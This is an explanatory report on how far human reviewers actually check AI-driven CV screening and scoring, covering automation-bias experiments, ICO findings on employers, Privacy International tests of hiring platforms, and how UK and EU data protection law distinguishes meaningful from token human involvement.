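The study's own summaries give different impressions of how much the professionals deferred to the AI. A conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues says the professionals followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, while EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) says they "largely ignored" it. Both could be right. If each decision was a choice between two people, someone who ignored the AI would still agree with it about half the time, so 55% would be only slightly above chance.

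On that reading, the professionals were much less suggestible than Wilson's online participants, but no better at correcting the tool. They tended to accept advice that fitted their own preferences, whether or not it was fair. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. An employer that measured only the override rate, the share of decisions that depart from the tool's recommendation, would see what looked like plenty of independent judgement, but overriding helps only if reviewers do it more often when the tool is wrong.

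### Less effort when the tool seems good

A reviewer may also stop looking for mistakes because she expects few. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, begins with a model of a recruiter for whom reading is costly. A tool gives each applicant a score *s* between 0 and 1, and a share *p* of all applicants are suitable. The number *a* is the tool's precision, where 1 means that the score is uninformative and higher values mean it is more reliable. The chance that an applicant with score *s* is suitable is then:

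P(suitable) = p·s^(a−1) ÷ [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

In the model, the recruiter gains 1 for a correct decision and loses *C* if she reads the file carefully, which always gives her the right answer. She reads only if the chance that accepting the candidate is correct lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. Outside that range, she is sure enough from the score to decide without reading.

Suppose half the applicants are suitable, the effort of reading an application is set at 0.1, and an applicant scores 0.2. If the tool's precision is 2, her chance of being suitable is 20%, so the recruiter reads her application. If the precision rises to 3, her chance falls to about 6%, which is below 0.1, so the recruiter rejects her unread. The recruiter now misses every suitable applicant with that score because the tool has improved. The recruiter's overall accuracy can therefore fall as the tool gets better,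 until the tool is so good that few suitable applicants are left to miss.

To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters from a freelancing platform, each with at least a year's experience, and paid them an average of about $40 an hour. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software job, one at a time, using only mathematical ability to decide whom to interview. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each person's real maths score. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

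He randomly gave the recruiters either no AI or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or practically always. He told them how accurate their tool was and let them practise with feedback before the 32 applications that counted.

| Tool | Tool's accuracy | Recruiter's accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75% | 30 |
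| Better AI | 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Near-perfect AI | over 99% | 85% | 19 |

The paper's main claim is that recruiters did worse with the better AI than with the weaker one. Their accuracy differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a second measure, which gave more credit for confident right answers, recruiters with the weaker AI scored higher, but the difference was only borderline significant (p between 0.05 and 0.06). The evidence for a difference in time spent is much stronger.

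Even that difference doesn't quite match the title. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. Only those who had been told that their tool made more mistakes spent longer, by ten seconds. The warning may have made them more careful, so employers may benefit more from warning recruiters about errors than from buying less accurate software.

Collins (2024) critiques the study in *Human-AI collaboration*. He points out that the better AI would have scored 85% alone but recruiters brought that down to 74%, so they must have overridden good recommendations much more often than they caught bad ones. He also notes that the descriptions of the two tools differed in several ways besides the percentage. For instance, the company was "very pleased" with one and "pleased" with the other, so it isn't clear what recruiters were reacting to. He expects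 the result on time to replicate but doubts that the result on accuracy will. The study was still unpublished when he wrote in December 2024.

The model is also limited by its assumption that careful reading always gives the right answer. In the experiment, recruiters who read without AI were right 72% of the time, so more reading and overriding could easily make decisions worse. More experienced recruiters were more inclined to go against the AI. This seems to have helped them with the weaker tool and hurt them with the near-perfect one, though these comparisons rest on small subgroups.

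This result is a problem for anyone who wants more overrides for their own sake, but the experiment measured one ability for which a test score exists. For most jobs an employer has no such score, and a tool may predict past hiring decisions accurately but be wrong about who would do the work well. The recruiter's disagreement could then be valuable, but nobody would have a correct answer to compare it with.

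### Time pressure and blame

Reviewers in these experiments worked under time pressure. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified candidate, to match real screening, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters took 20 to 30 seconds over applications that contained little information. Neither experiment varied the time allowed, so we can't tell from them how much of the deference came from haste. The 36 seconds per application in the earlier company example is in the same range.

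Agreeing with the score is also usually safer for the reviewer. If she invites someone with a score of 30 and the hire goes badly, her manager may ask why she ignored the tool. If she rejects someone with the same score who would have been excellent, nobody will find out. And if someone with a score of 90 turns out badly, she can put part of the blame on the tool.

This reasoning is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it in hiring. In interviews after the European experiment, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override. Dell'Acqua's bonus rewarded correct overrides and correct agreements equally, and Wilson's participants had no employer to answer to. Both experiments therefore leave out the fear of blame, and may underestimate how much recruiters defer at companies that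 require a written explanation only for disagreement.

### Fairer shortlists on a Danish platform

The evidence most favourable to human review comes from ordinary work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that its recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya works at the company. The recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy, usually 15 to 25, rather than screening applicants. For each vacancy, an AI first recommends 100 candidates. The recruiter can check or skip this list before searching the database by hand.

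The study measures gender balance with a ratio:

ratio = share of available women selected ÷ share of available men selected

If recruiters contact 8 of every 1,000 women in the database and 10 of every 1,000 men, the ratio is 0.8. A ratio of 1 means that women and men have the same chance. The main averages were:

| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI's 100 recommendations, all jobs | 0.642 |
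| The AI's top picks, all jobs | 0.699 |
| Contacted from the AI's list after a recruiter checked it | 0.791 |
| Contacted by manual search after skipping the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by manual search after checking the list | 0.876 |
| Everyone contacted in jobs where the recruiter checked the list | 0.854 |

For each job, the "top picks" are the AI's highest-ranked candidates, equal in number to those the recruiter actually contacted. The ratio would therefore have been 0.699 if the software had contacted people by itself. When recruiters checked the list, the ratio was 0.791. A fairer baseline is 0.710, the ratio for the AI's top picks in only the jobs where someone checked them. The improvement from 0.710 to 0.791 is still substantial, and differences between jobs can't explain it because both numbers come from the same vacancies.

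Kaya and Bogers also argue that people and AI together did better than people alone, at 0.854 against 0.813. This is less certain, because recruiters chose which lists to check, partly by the job's apparent difficulty and industry. The AI's top picks averaged 0.710 in checked jobs and 0.699 overall, which implies roughly 0.68 in skipped jobs. The AI's picks for checked jobs were therefore about 0.03 better balanced before recruiters reviewed them, which could explain much of the 0.041 difference. Kaya and Bogers report this difference as 0.063, which is the gap between 0.876 and 0.813, so their claim that it is statistically significant is also in doubt.

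The order of work may matter, but the study can't isolate its effect because recruiters always saw the AI's list before searching by hand. Even those who skipped the list had it on their screens. Manual searches made after checking the list produced the best-balanced group of all, at 0.876, whereas simple anchoring would predict candidates similar to those on the list. This is possibly because recruiters had already taken what they wanted from the list and searched for what it lacked. Before recruiters chose anyone, the candidates who came up in these searches were better balanced than those in jobs where recruiters skipped the list (0.754 against 0.687), so either the recruiters searched differently or the jobs were different.

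Gender balance was better among the candidates recruiters looked at more closely. In nearly every comparison, the ratio rose from the candidates recruiters saw, to those whose CVs they opened, to those they contacted. Jobindex had also removed names and photos from its search results and stopped asking new users for their gender, which may have helped. The researchers inferred gender from first names for many CVs, but the results followed the same pattern when they used only people who had stated their gender.

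The ratio measures balance among everyone in the database, not among people qualified for the job. A search for electricians will have a low ratio partly because most electricians are men. The ratio also doesn't measure whether recruiters contacted the right women or men. Jobindex doesn't know who was hired, but candidates did not respond less favourably when the balance was better.

### Why the studies disagree

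The studies put different people in front of different tasks, which explains some of the disagreement.

| Study | Reviewers | Task | Response to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Online workers | Pick 4 of 8 biographies | Used good advice in part, ignored random advice |
| Wilson and colleagues | Online participants | Pick 3 of 5 CVs | Closely matched its racial preferences |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | HR and banking professionals | Hiring or lending decisions | Followed fair and unfair advice equally often |
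| Dell’Acqua | Freelance recruiters | Judge 44 applications one by one | Took more time with a weaker tool, overrode a better one too often |
| Kaya and Bogers | Recruiters at work | Choose from 100 suggestions, then search | Chose a better gender balance than the AI |

Hiring experience and scepticism about AI may not stop reviewers from copying its recommendations. Wilson's participants followed the AI more closely than the European professionals did, but they were choosing between equally good candidates, so copying made more sense for them. Within that experiment, people with hiring experience behaved much like the others. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who said they were sceptical of AI sometimes defaulted to accepting its inconsistent recommendations.

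Reviewers seem to follow an unreliable tool less often when they know how often it is wrong. Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew their tool's error rate and had feedback to check it against, and they followed less reliable tools less often, though they still had to guess which recommendations were wrong. Wilson's participants were given no error rate or feedback. A recruiter at work is somewhere in between, since a vendor may advertise an accuracy figure, but the employer never learns about mistakes among the people it rejects. The recruiter is also unlikely to know whether the errors fall mainly on one group.

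### Applicants whose files stay closed

In all the experiments, reviewers had few enough people to consider each one individually. The results are therefore good evidence about the graduate if she ranks 150th and the recruiter opens her file with the score beside it. Anchoring might then lower the recruiter's rating of her from 70 to 55. If she ranks 6,000th and nobody opens her file, the recruiter has no opinion of her that the score could distort, and the tool's score of 40 is the only assessment she gets.

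The findings about bias training and about noticing a tool's mistakes don't apply to unopened applications either, because both depend on what a reviewer does with a file she has opened. In the earlier example, even a recruiter with perfect judgement and no automation bias would miss the 400 suitable applicants whose applications nobody read.

The argument about effort carries over better. In Dell'Acqua's model, suppose that one applicant in ten is suitable and the effort of reading an application is 0.1. Everyone with a score below 0.5 then has less than a 10% chance of being suitable, however precise the tool is, so the recruiter rejects them all unread. To do this, she only needs to believe that the tool is better than nothing. His experiment doesn't test this prediction directly, because his recruiters had to decide on every application and the applications weren't sorted by merit.

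The improvement at Jobindex from 0.710 to 0.791 came from choosing among candidates the AI had already listed, so it can't help anyone the AI left off. The manual search could reach those people, and it produced the better-balanced group. A recruiter could in principle search an applicant tracking system this way and find someone at number 6,000. But Jobindex recruiters saw an average of 106 CVs per vacancy, out of more than 180,000, and didn't have to consider or reject the rest because those people hadn't applied for the job. An employer with 10,000 applicants must answer every one, including those whom neither the ranking nor the search brought to anyone's attention.

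## What employers do in practice

Researchers can watch how reviewers use scores in an experiment, but employers seldom let outsiders watch them hire. Most of the evidence about ordinary hiring therefore comes from employers and recruiters describing their own work. Their descriptions nearly always include a person who makes the decision, but don't reliably show how much that person does.

### Employers who called it decision support

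The ICO published *Recruitment rewired* on 31 March 2026, after hearing from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers all volunteered, and the exercise was neither an audit nor an investigation. Some were only running pilots. Others the ICO first contacted had stopped using automated recruitment because they no longer needed it.

Most of the employers told the ICO that their tools were decision support. Hiring managers had to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and pick candidates for the next stage by hand, so the employers believed a person was deciding. The ICO concluded from the evidence that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. The employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The problem was most noticeable in rejections.

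The ICO is less clear about how common this was. In one chapter it writes that the evidence indicated solely automated decisions. In the executive summary it writes that many employers are "likely relying" on them, and elsewhere only that some may have misjudged their tools. It gives no figures for any of these statements.

The ICO's case study of the manager who glances at red candidates before rejecting them shows how an employer can be wrong in good faith about its own process. The training material told managers to review every score, so an inspector who read it would have concluded that a person reviews every candidate. If the manager also read some amber candidates' answers and skipped others, two people with the same colour would get different kinds of decision, one human and one automated.

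This mistake affects what applicants learn and what they can do about a rejection. Employers who believed that a person was deciding had not put in place the safeguards that the law requires for solely automated decisions. The ICO found that most of their privacy information was too general. Applicants could tell that a tool was involved when they took an online personality assessment, for example, but many employers did not tell them that it could decide their application. Many employers did have an ordinary procedure for contesting a decision and having a person review it, which the ICO considered a good basis for improvement. Many had not fully checked their results for bias, although a few did so regularly.

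The ICO names no employers or tools. Because it studied processes instead of outcomes, its findings can't show how many applicants the employers rejected without reading their applications, or how many of those applicants were suitable. The choice of employers could also bias the findings in either direction. Companies that expected criticism had good reason not to volunteer, so practice elsewhere may be worse. But the ICO set out to examine major employers, which probably automate more than small ones. More employers are likely to face the problem soon. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) cites an Institute of Student Employers survey in which 70% of employers expected to use more AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years.

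### What the developers had intended

The regulator, the ICO, had already audited companies that make these tools, with their consent, between August 2023 and May 2024 (*AI tools in recruitment*, 2024). Auditors read policies and design documents, interviewed staff and made 296 recommendations. The companies accepted 97% in full and the rest in part. The audits did not cover generative AI.

The developers had all designed their tools to support human recruiters, not to make decisions alone. The ICO advised them to prevent customers from rejecting candidates solely on a fit score, and to state the tools' intended use in contracts, marketing and training. Its later findings suggest that some customers were still rejecting candidates on the score alone.

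Developers' expectations about how customers will use a tool also affect how accurate they try to make it. One developer had launched a tool with no planned accuracy test, relying on it being "at least better than random". The tool's grades covered very limited areas, the developer told managers in training that the grades were only indicative, and the tool learned from recruiters' corrections. The ICO observed that being better than random would usually not be enough if the tool made decisions without human intervention. If managers open only the files with high grades, nobody corrects mistakes in the low grades, and the tool can't learn from them.

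A developer and an employer can each assume that the other is catching the errors. In one of the ICO's cases, a developer relied on recruiters to report unsuitable suggestions without telling them this or giving them a way to do it. Another developer scored written interview answers, and its privacy policy referred candidates to the employers' policies, which referred them back to the developer's. Some developers did better, reading a random sample of their tool's grades and monitoring how many grades recruiters changed.

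### Surveys of rejection and checking

Surveys of employers seem to conflict. In the Zinc survey, 37% of HR professionals reported automating rejections entirely. In a government survey, 84% of businesses using AI reported at least some human input or checking, and 2% reported none.

The Zinc figure is hard to interpret. "Automating rejections" could mean that software decides whom to reject, or that it sends the emails after a person has decided. The survey also counted professionals, not employers or applicants. The Global Recruiter's *AI used by 73 per cent of Recruiters* reports that 62% relied on AI to screen candidates and 47% used it to move candidates through the hiring process. The headline figure is uncertain too, because sources define it differently. The Global Recruiter's article describes the 73% as those who use AI because it is a business priority, whereas Knowles's *AI reshapes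 UK recruitment, sparking concerns over empathy loss* (2025) describes them as those who use AI at any point in hiring. Zinc had a commercial interest in the results, which it used to promote a downloadable report called *How to Lose a Candidate in 10 Days* (Kampen, 2025, *10 recruiting stats you need to help improve your candidate journey*).

The government survey had a sounder method but asked a much broader question. For the *AI Adoption Research Report* from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025 and asked for the person responsible for technology. Of these, 700 used AI. The web edition, *AI Adoption Research*, shows that 67% reported "significant" checking and 17% reported "some", for a total of 84%. Another 10% reported "a little".

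The question covered every use of AI, and most of these businesses were not using it to choose staff. Only 26% of those using or planning to use AI used it, or wanted to, in human resources. In follow-up interviews for *AI Adoption Research*, one business described proofreading a blog post that ChatGPT had drafted. Few businesses had a set procedure for checking, and it was usually left to whoever had used the tool. Proofreading a blog post means reading all of it, but a recruiter can check the top of a ranked list thoroughly while leaving almost all of the list unread.

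A better survey, one that asked only about hiring, would still not show whether the checking is real. The head of technology at the company in the earlier example could truthfully report significant checking without mentioning the 8,800 unread applicants. The manager who glances at the reds could also truthfully report looking at every candidate. Some reviewers, like those in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, don't know how much a score affects them. Employers also have a legal incentive, which Wagner described, to say that a person decides.

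The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the costs and benefits of new guidance, shows that reported use of automated decision-making depends heavily on how organisations classify their systems. Only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported using it in 2024, though 10% of large ones did. The regulator notes that many organisations classify their systems as decision support, and infers that automated decisions are rare because many systems keep some human involvement. *Recruitment rewired*, published the same month, gives a reason to doubt this inference, at least for hiring, because most of the employers it covers had also classified their systems as decision support.

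### Recruiters who feel in control

Recruiters may say in an interview that they make the decisions, then describe something different. Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), for about an hour each, between September and December 2025. They looked only for people who had used generative AI in hiring. They found 19 by messaging 560 people on LinkedIn and the other three through acquaintances and referrals.

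The recruiters overwhelmingly felt in control of hiring decisions, and many described the AI's work as low-level assistance. One used an AI agent that screened CVs by itself. She said she could "almost blindly" send the 15% it approved on to interview, and that she still felt in control because she was the responsible one. But a person can be responsible for a decision without controlling it. Another recruiter trusted her screening tool enough that she didn't feel she had to double-check the candidates it filtered out.

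Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" because it also shapes the material that recruiters use to judge people. Recruiters used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and to summarise interviews. One director's team used an AI-written rubric without reviewing it, and its seventh item, a criterion that did not belong there and that interviewers had not asked about, led to inappropriate rankings. Another recruiter put AI summaries of interviews in the file for the hiring manager, and said that people very rarely went back to the transcript. Even a manager who reads a successful applicant's file carefully may therefore see only what the software selected.

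Many of the recruiters had not really chosen to work this way. One recruiter's company had set a goal for the following year of using AI to be more productive, and another recruiter said her company was asking for it. Others feared falling behind competitors, or needed help with the large number of applications that candidates were producing with AI. One complained that salespeople were applying to be content editors.

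Recruiters disagreed about how much they gained from using AI. One said it could save 60% of the day, but another had seen no company's placements rise much because of it. Some of the time saved went on writing prompts, fixing poor output and checking whether applicants were real people. Surati and colleagues interpret the 22 differing accounts they collected as showing marginal gains, but they did not measure anyone's output.

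The recruiters also described losing skills, or never acquiring them. One said of reading CVs by hand, "I'm not going to read that." A recruiter with a year's experience worried that she couldn't do her job without ChatGPT. Another used AI to write screening questions about technologies she did not understand, and compared herself to someone reading from a prompter. Recruiters gained skills too. For example, one learned to write Excel formulas from ChatGPT's explanations. Interviews held at one point in time can't establish that anyone's skills declined. But if skills do decline, reviewers become less competent to change a result, and competence is one of the ICO's conditions for meaningful involvement.

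### The same CV with different scores

Outsiders can test hiring software directly, even without access to an employer's recruiters. Privacy International did this with free trials of two platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026, and published the results on 9 July. The testers set up ten identical vacancies for a legal officer and ten for a technologist (Privacy International, *Technical Annex*, 2026). A staff member applied to all ten vacancies for each role with the same CV, then repeated the applications with a CV that ChatGPT had written from the job advert and a list of previous jobs.

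Talenteria gave identical applications different scores, ranging from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 for the legal officer and from 1.9 to 3.3 for the technologist. Manatal was more consistent. It gave eight of the ten technologist applications a 28% match but scored the other two differently. In a separate test, Talenteria's automated video interview gave the same scripted answers for the legal officer scores from 4.9 to 6.0.

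This weakens the argument that automated scoring is consistent. A fixed formula gives the same CV the same score every time, but a language model usually generates its output partly at random. Two of the ten identical legal officer applications scored below 6. With a cut-off of 6, that candidate would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of being rejected for reasons unrelated to her CV. Talenteria (2026) replied that some variability is possible, and that qualified human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. That is true, but a recruiter who sees a score of 5.5 cannot know that another run might have produced a 7.

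The AI-written CVs that outscored the human-written ones had unfilled placeholders where the candidate's degree should have been. On Talenteria, the technologist's AI-written CV always scored at least 4.4, and the human-written one at most 3.3. The human-written CVs were bare lists of education and jobs, whereas ChatGPT had the full advert and instructions to use it, so a person who carefully tailored her own CV might have done just as well. Talenteria gave a similar explanation, that a heavily tailored CV contains more matching terms.

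The recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed, by contrast, treated a CV that matched the advert too well as a warning sign. If both patterns are common, software puts closely tailored CVs at the top, where recruiters read and distrust them, while plainer CVs go unread further down.

Neither platform explained how it calculated its scores, even in the written summaries it produced of each candidate's strengths and weaknesses. The wording of these summaries also varied between identical applications. Talenteria gave 7 out of 10 to a candidate who, according to its summary, had less than three of the seven years' experience needed for a higher score and little depth in human rights work. On Manatal, a candidate's match rose from 60% to 70% when Privacy International added a requirement for proficiency in any of the six official United Nations languages, although the CV listed no language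 qualifications. Some increase is understandable because the CV was written in English, one of the six, but Manatal did not show why the increase was ten points.

Privacy International also found that both platforms presented the automated assessment as the default and encouraged employers to rely on it over the CV. On Talenteria, a recruiter could move a candidate to another folder but could not correct the score. A colleague who found a low-scoring candidate among those accepted might have taken the placement for a mistake. Talenteria now lets recruiters replace the score with their own, but the software's score still comes first, so they may anchor on it.

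These were small tests of two products, with two real people behind all the applications. Manatal did not respond to the findings. The tested version of Talenteria used GPT-4-generation OpenAI models. The company now uses the GPT-5 family, so its current scores may be more stable or less stable than those in the test. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, and some customers can choose which OpenAI model to use, so an applicant's score may depend on when they apply and which model the employer chose.

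### Products that sort applicants themselves

Some products score candidates and then move them to the next stage or out of the process. Talenteria's "Screening Rules" let an employer set score thresholds that determine where the software files each applicant. In Privacy International's set-up, applicants scoring below 6 were supposed to go to a reject folder, those between 6 and 9 to interview, and those above 9 to an offer folder.

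The sorting did not work reliably in the trial. All the technologist applications scored below 6, but the software rejected only two of them. Both had scored 2.83, and the software did not reject others with the same score. It also failed to file three of the legal officer applications, including one with a score of 7. Privacy International could not tell whether a real applicant in the reject folder would have received an automatic email.

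Talenteria also offers knockout questions with free-text answers. One question in the test asked which programming languages the candidate knew, and the expected answer listed Java, C++, C#, Python and JavaScript. The candidate named three of these, along with Rust and SQL, and got one star out of four and the label "No match". Talenteria said customers should use knockout questions for strict requirements such as a licence or permission to work, but the trial's set-up page did not include that guidance.

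Talenteria says its product supports recruiters and is not intended to be the sole basis for a rejection. It leaves responsibility with the employer. The human checkpoints it mentions are mostly optional. For example, recruiters "can" review the recording, transcript, summary and score of an automated interview before making a decision. Privacy International found that nobody had to approve an interview score before the platform attached it to the candidate. Someone chooses the thresholds, but that is design work, which the ICO does not count as involvement in a decision.

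Talenteria also argues, reasonably, that its AI always processes the whole CV and may notice relevant experience that a busy recruiter would miss. Automated interviews can also give more applicants a chance to present themselves. An assessment by software may be better than none for someone whom no recruiter would have reached, but it can't serve as a check on the software.

Vendors also promote their products by how much reading time they save. Workday's *The peace treaty*, a marketing page about the company's use of AI in its own hiring, claims a 57% drop in time spent reviewing CVs. That could mean that recruiters read every CV faster, or that they read fewer. If the company in the earlier example cut its 100 hours by the same proportion, its recruiters would have 43 hours left. They could read all 1,200 applications at about two minutes each, or spend five minutes on each and read only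 516, leaving almost 700 unread that they used to read.

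## How British and European law tells real involvement from token involvement

When recruiters stop reading 700 applications they used to read, those applicants' legal position may change. Data protection law in Britain and the EU puts extra duties on an employer whose decision about someone is both significant and solely automated. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or affects them about as seriously. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), gives recruitment without meaningful human involvement as an example.

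An employer can hardly argue that a rejection is trivial, so its main way to avoid the extra duties is to show that a person was involved. Wagner described this incentive, and regulators and courts have had to find ways to check employers' claims.

### The EU rule and the British one

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, a blog post by a compliance software company, lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An employer that relies on contract or consent must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. It must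 also tell applicants that it makes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic (Articles 13 and 14, according to Legal 500's *Algorithmic Transparency At Work*, 2026).

Consent rarely helps an employer, because it has to be free, and an applicant who must agree or lose her chance has little choice. The contract exception is more promising. The Article 29 Working Party's 2018 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for a popular position may need fully automated means to remove irrelevant ones before it can draw up a shortlist. The ICO's company with 10,000 applications could try to rely on this. But the guidelines also interpret "necessary" narrowly, and reading every application would take the company about 833 hours, which is expensive for 100 jobs but possible. The guidelines' example is also about removing irrelevant applications,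 whereas a fit score mostly ranks plausible applicants.

Britain had much the same rule until 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling (the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone). Article 22B restricts decisions based wholly or partly on special category data, such as data about health, ethnicity, religion or trade union membership. Article 22C lists the safeguards. Article 22D lets the government make regulations, including ones that declare particular kinds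 of human involvement to be meaningful or not.

| | EU GDPR, Article 22 | UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards |
| Permitted grounds | Contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent | Most lawful bases, including an employer's legitimate interests, but not the separate "recognised legitimate interest" basis |
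| Special category data | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a contract or legal authorisation combined with a substantial public interest condition |
| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view, a right to contest | The same three, plus information about the decision |
| Meaning of "solely" | Left to regulators and courts | No meaningful human involvement |

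The stricter British rule on special category data could apply to more hiring tools than employers expect. CVs often mention a disability, a post in a trade union or work for a religious charity. If a language model scores the whole text, the employer may find it hard to show that none of this information affected the score.

For other data, the reform makes it much less risky for a British employer to admit that a decision was automated. In the EU, if an employer loses the argument about human involvement, all its rejections of unread applications may be unlawful. A British employer can now say openly that a tool rejected everyone below rank 1,200, provided it tells those applicants and reviews their cases if they ask. If one in twenty of the 8,800 applicants whose applications went unread asked for a review, reading their applications at five minutes each would take about 37 hours, compared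 with 733 hours for all 8,800. But fewer might ask in practice, and the job may already be filled by the time a reviewer agrees that someone deserved an interview.

The new British rule is not retroactive. The ICO gathered its evidence from employers between March 2025 and January 2026, so any solely automated rejections those employers made in that period fell under the old prohibition. Some may have been unlawful even if the employer had fully informed the applicants. The EU's equivalent of the old rule still applies when British companies hire in the EU. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) stresses that the EU has not loosened its restrictions, so a company that uses one tool in London and Madrid can't assume one procedure will satisfy both sets of rules.

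### Four outcomes in one hiring process

The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* describes an employer that asks candidates to complete a personality test, a game-based skills test or a written interview with a chatbot, or uses an AI tool to assess their written applications. A hiring manager chooses the desired traits in advance, and the tool calculates a fit score for each candidate.

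The tool first emails a pre-written rejection to everyone below a minimum pass mark. The ICO classes this as a solely automated decision. The manager's earlier choice of traits doesn't change that classification, because it is design work.

The tool then ranks the remaining candidates, and hiring managers offer interviews to the highest scorers. A manager rejects the others by hand, without considering every application. The ICO classes this as solely automated too, and it is very close to what happens to the graduate at number 6,000.

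The ICO leaves some doubt about whether a rejection counts as automated when the manager did consider the candidate. Suppose she reads 1,200 of 10,000 applications, interviews 300 of those candidates, and rejects everyone else. The use case groups together everyone who wasn't interviewed, which could suggest that all 9,700 rejections were automated. But in its draft guidance, the ICO tells employers to apply the criteria for meaningful involvement to each decision about a person. On that basis, the 900 rejected candidates whose applications she read got a human decision, assuming she really weighed their applications, but the other 8,800 did not.

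Under the same principle, checking a few of the 8,800 applications changes the legal status of only those few. The ICO considers ad hoc spot checks insufficient because the unchecked decisions still lack human involvement, though the checks can help find errors. A review after the rejection comes too late to change the decision's status. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system sets credit limits automatically and an employee looks at a case only if the customer complains. The bank's original decision is still automated, although the later review may satisfy one of the safeguards.

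The third outcome in the hiring example follows a face-to-face interview. When a manager appoints or rejects someone based on the interview, the decision is not solely automated, even if software chose whom to interview. This conclusion does not cover the people who weren't invited.

The ICO doesn't require an elaborate review. In another of its examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager looks at the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. The manager has only one person's record to check and a real choice about what to do, so the review could be quite short. Hiring managers with thousands of applicants fail the test mainly because they don't review most applicants even briefly.

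The draft also gives a practical answer to a question Binns and Veale raise, whether a decision is significant because it could harm people or only if it does. Under the draft, an employer that makes decisions at scale should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it can confidently identify who is significantly affected and who isn't. An employer can't tell which applicants would have got the job if someone had read their applications, so in practice it should offer the safeguards to all those whose applications went unread.

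### Can a fixed rule be a decision?

The fourth outcome is a rejection over a knockout question, which the ICO excludes from the rules on automated decisions. Its draft guidance compares this to a payment machine rejecting a type of card because the business has decided not to accept it.

This reasoning works well for the right to work in the UK, because the requirement is the same for everyone, the answer is normally clear, and a reviewer couldn't waive it. It works less well for some other requirements. The ICO includes qualifications among its examples, and an applicant with an equivalent foreign degree might answer "no" when a recruiter reading her application would have accepted the degree. A question about working full-time in an office would exclude some disabled people and carers without evaluating anyone. They might have a discrimination claim against the requirement, but they would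 have no right under the ADM rules to ask a person to reconsider.

Employers could also build a scoring system out of fixed rules. Suppose a form has ten yes-or-no questions and the software rejects anyone who answers "yes" to fewer than seven. The total is a crude fit score with a pass mark, which the ICO treats as automated decision-making, even though a person wrote every question and chose the number seven, and each part looks like a knockout question. The ICO's *What is ADM?* says a system can fall within the rules without using AI or complex algorithms. Talenteria's free-text knockout questions are even further from a fixed rule, because the software has to judge how well an answer matches the expected one.

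European guidance gives the exclusion even less support. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines give speeding fines based purely on speed camera evidence as an example of automated decision-making that doesn't necessarily involve profiling. A speed camera applies a limit that people set in advance, much as a form applies a right-to-work rule. If the comparison holds, rejecting someone over a knockout question is also an automated decision in the EU, and the employer needs an exception to justify it. The employer could probably justify the right-to-work question easily, but would have more trouble with a qualification that the job doesn't really need.

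### The status of the British guidance

The ICO's detailed guidance on automated decisions still appears to be a draft. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the previous version stays available until the new one is final. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final text would follow in the summer, while Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* said it was expected later in the year. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, listed "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among the regulator's next steps. That phrase doesn't name the draft, but it suggests the guidance was not yet final.

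Since 12 May 2026, the ICO has also had a duty to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. According to Mondaq's article, the code will probably not take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, which gives it more weight than ordinary guidance. For now, the hiring examples are a regulator's interpretation, and a court could disagree.

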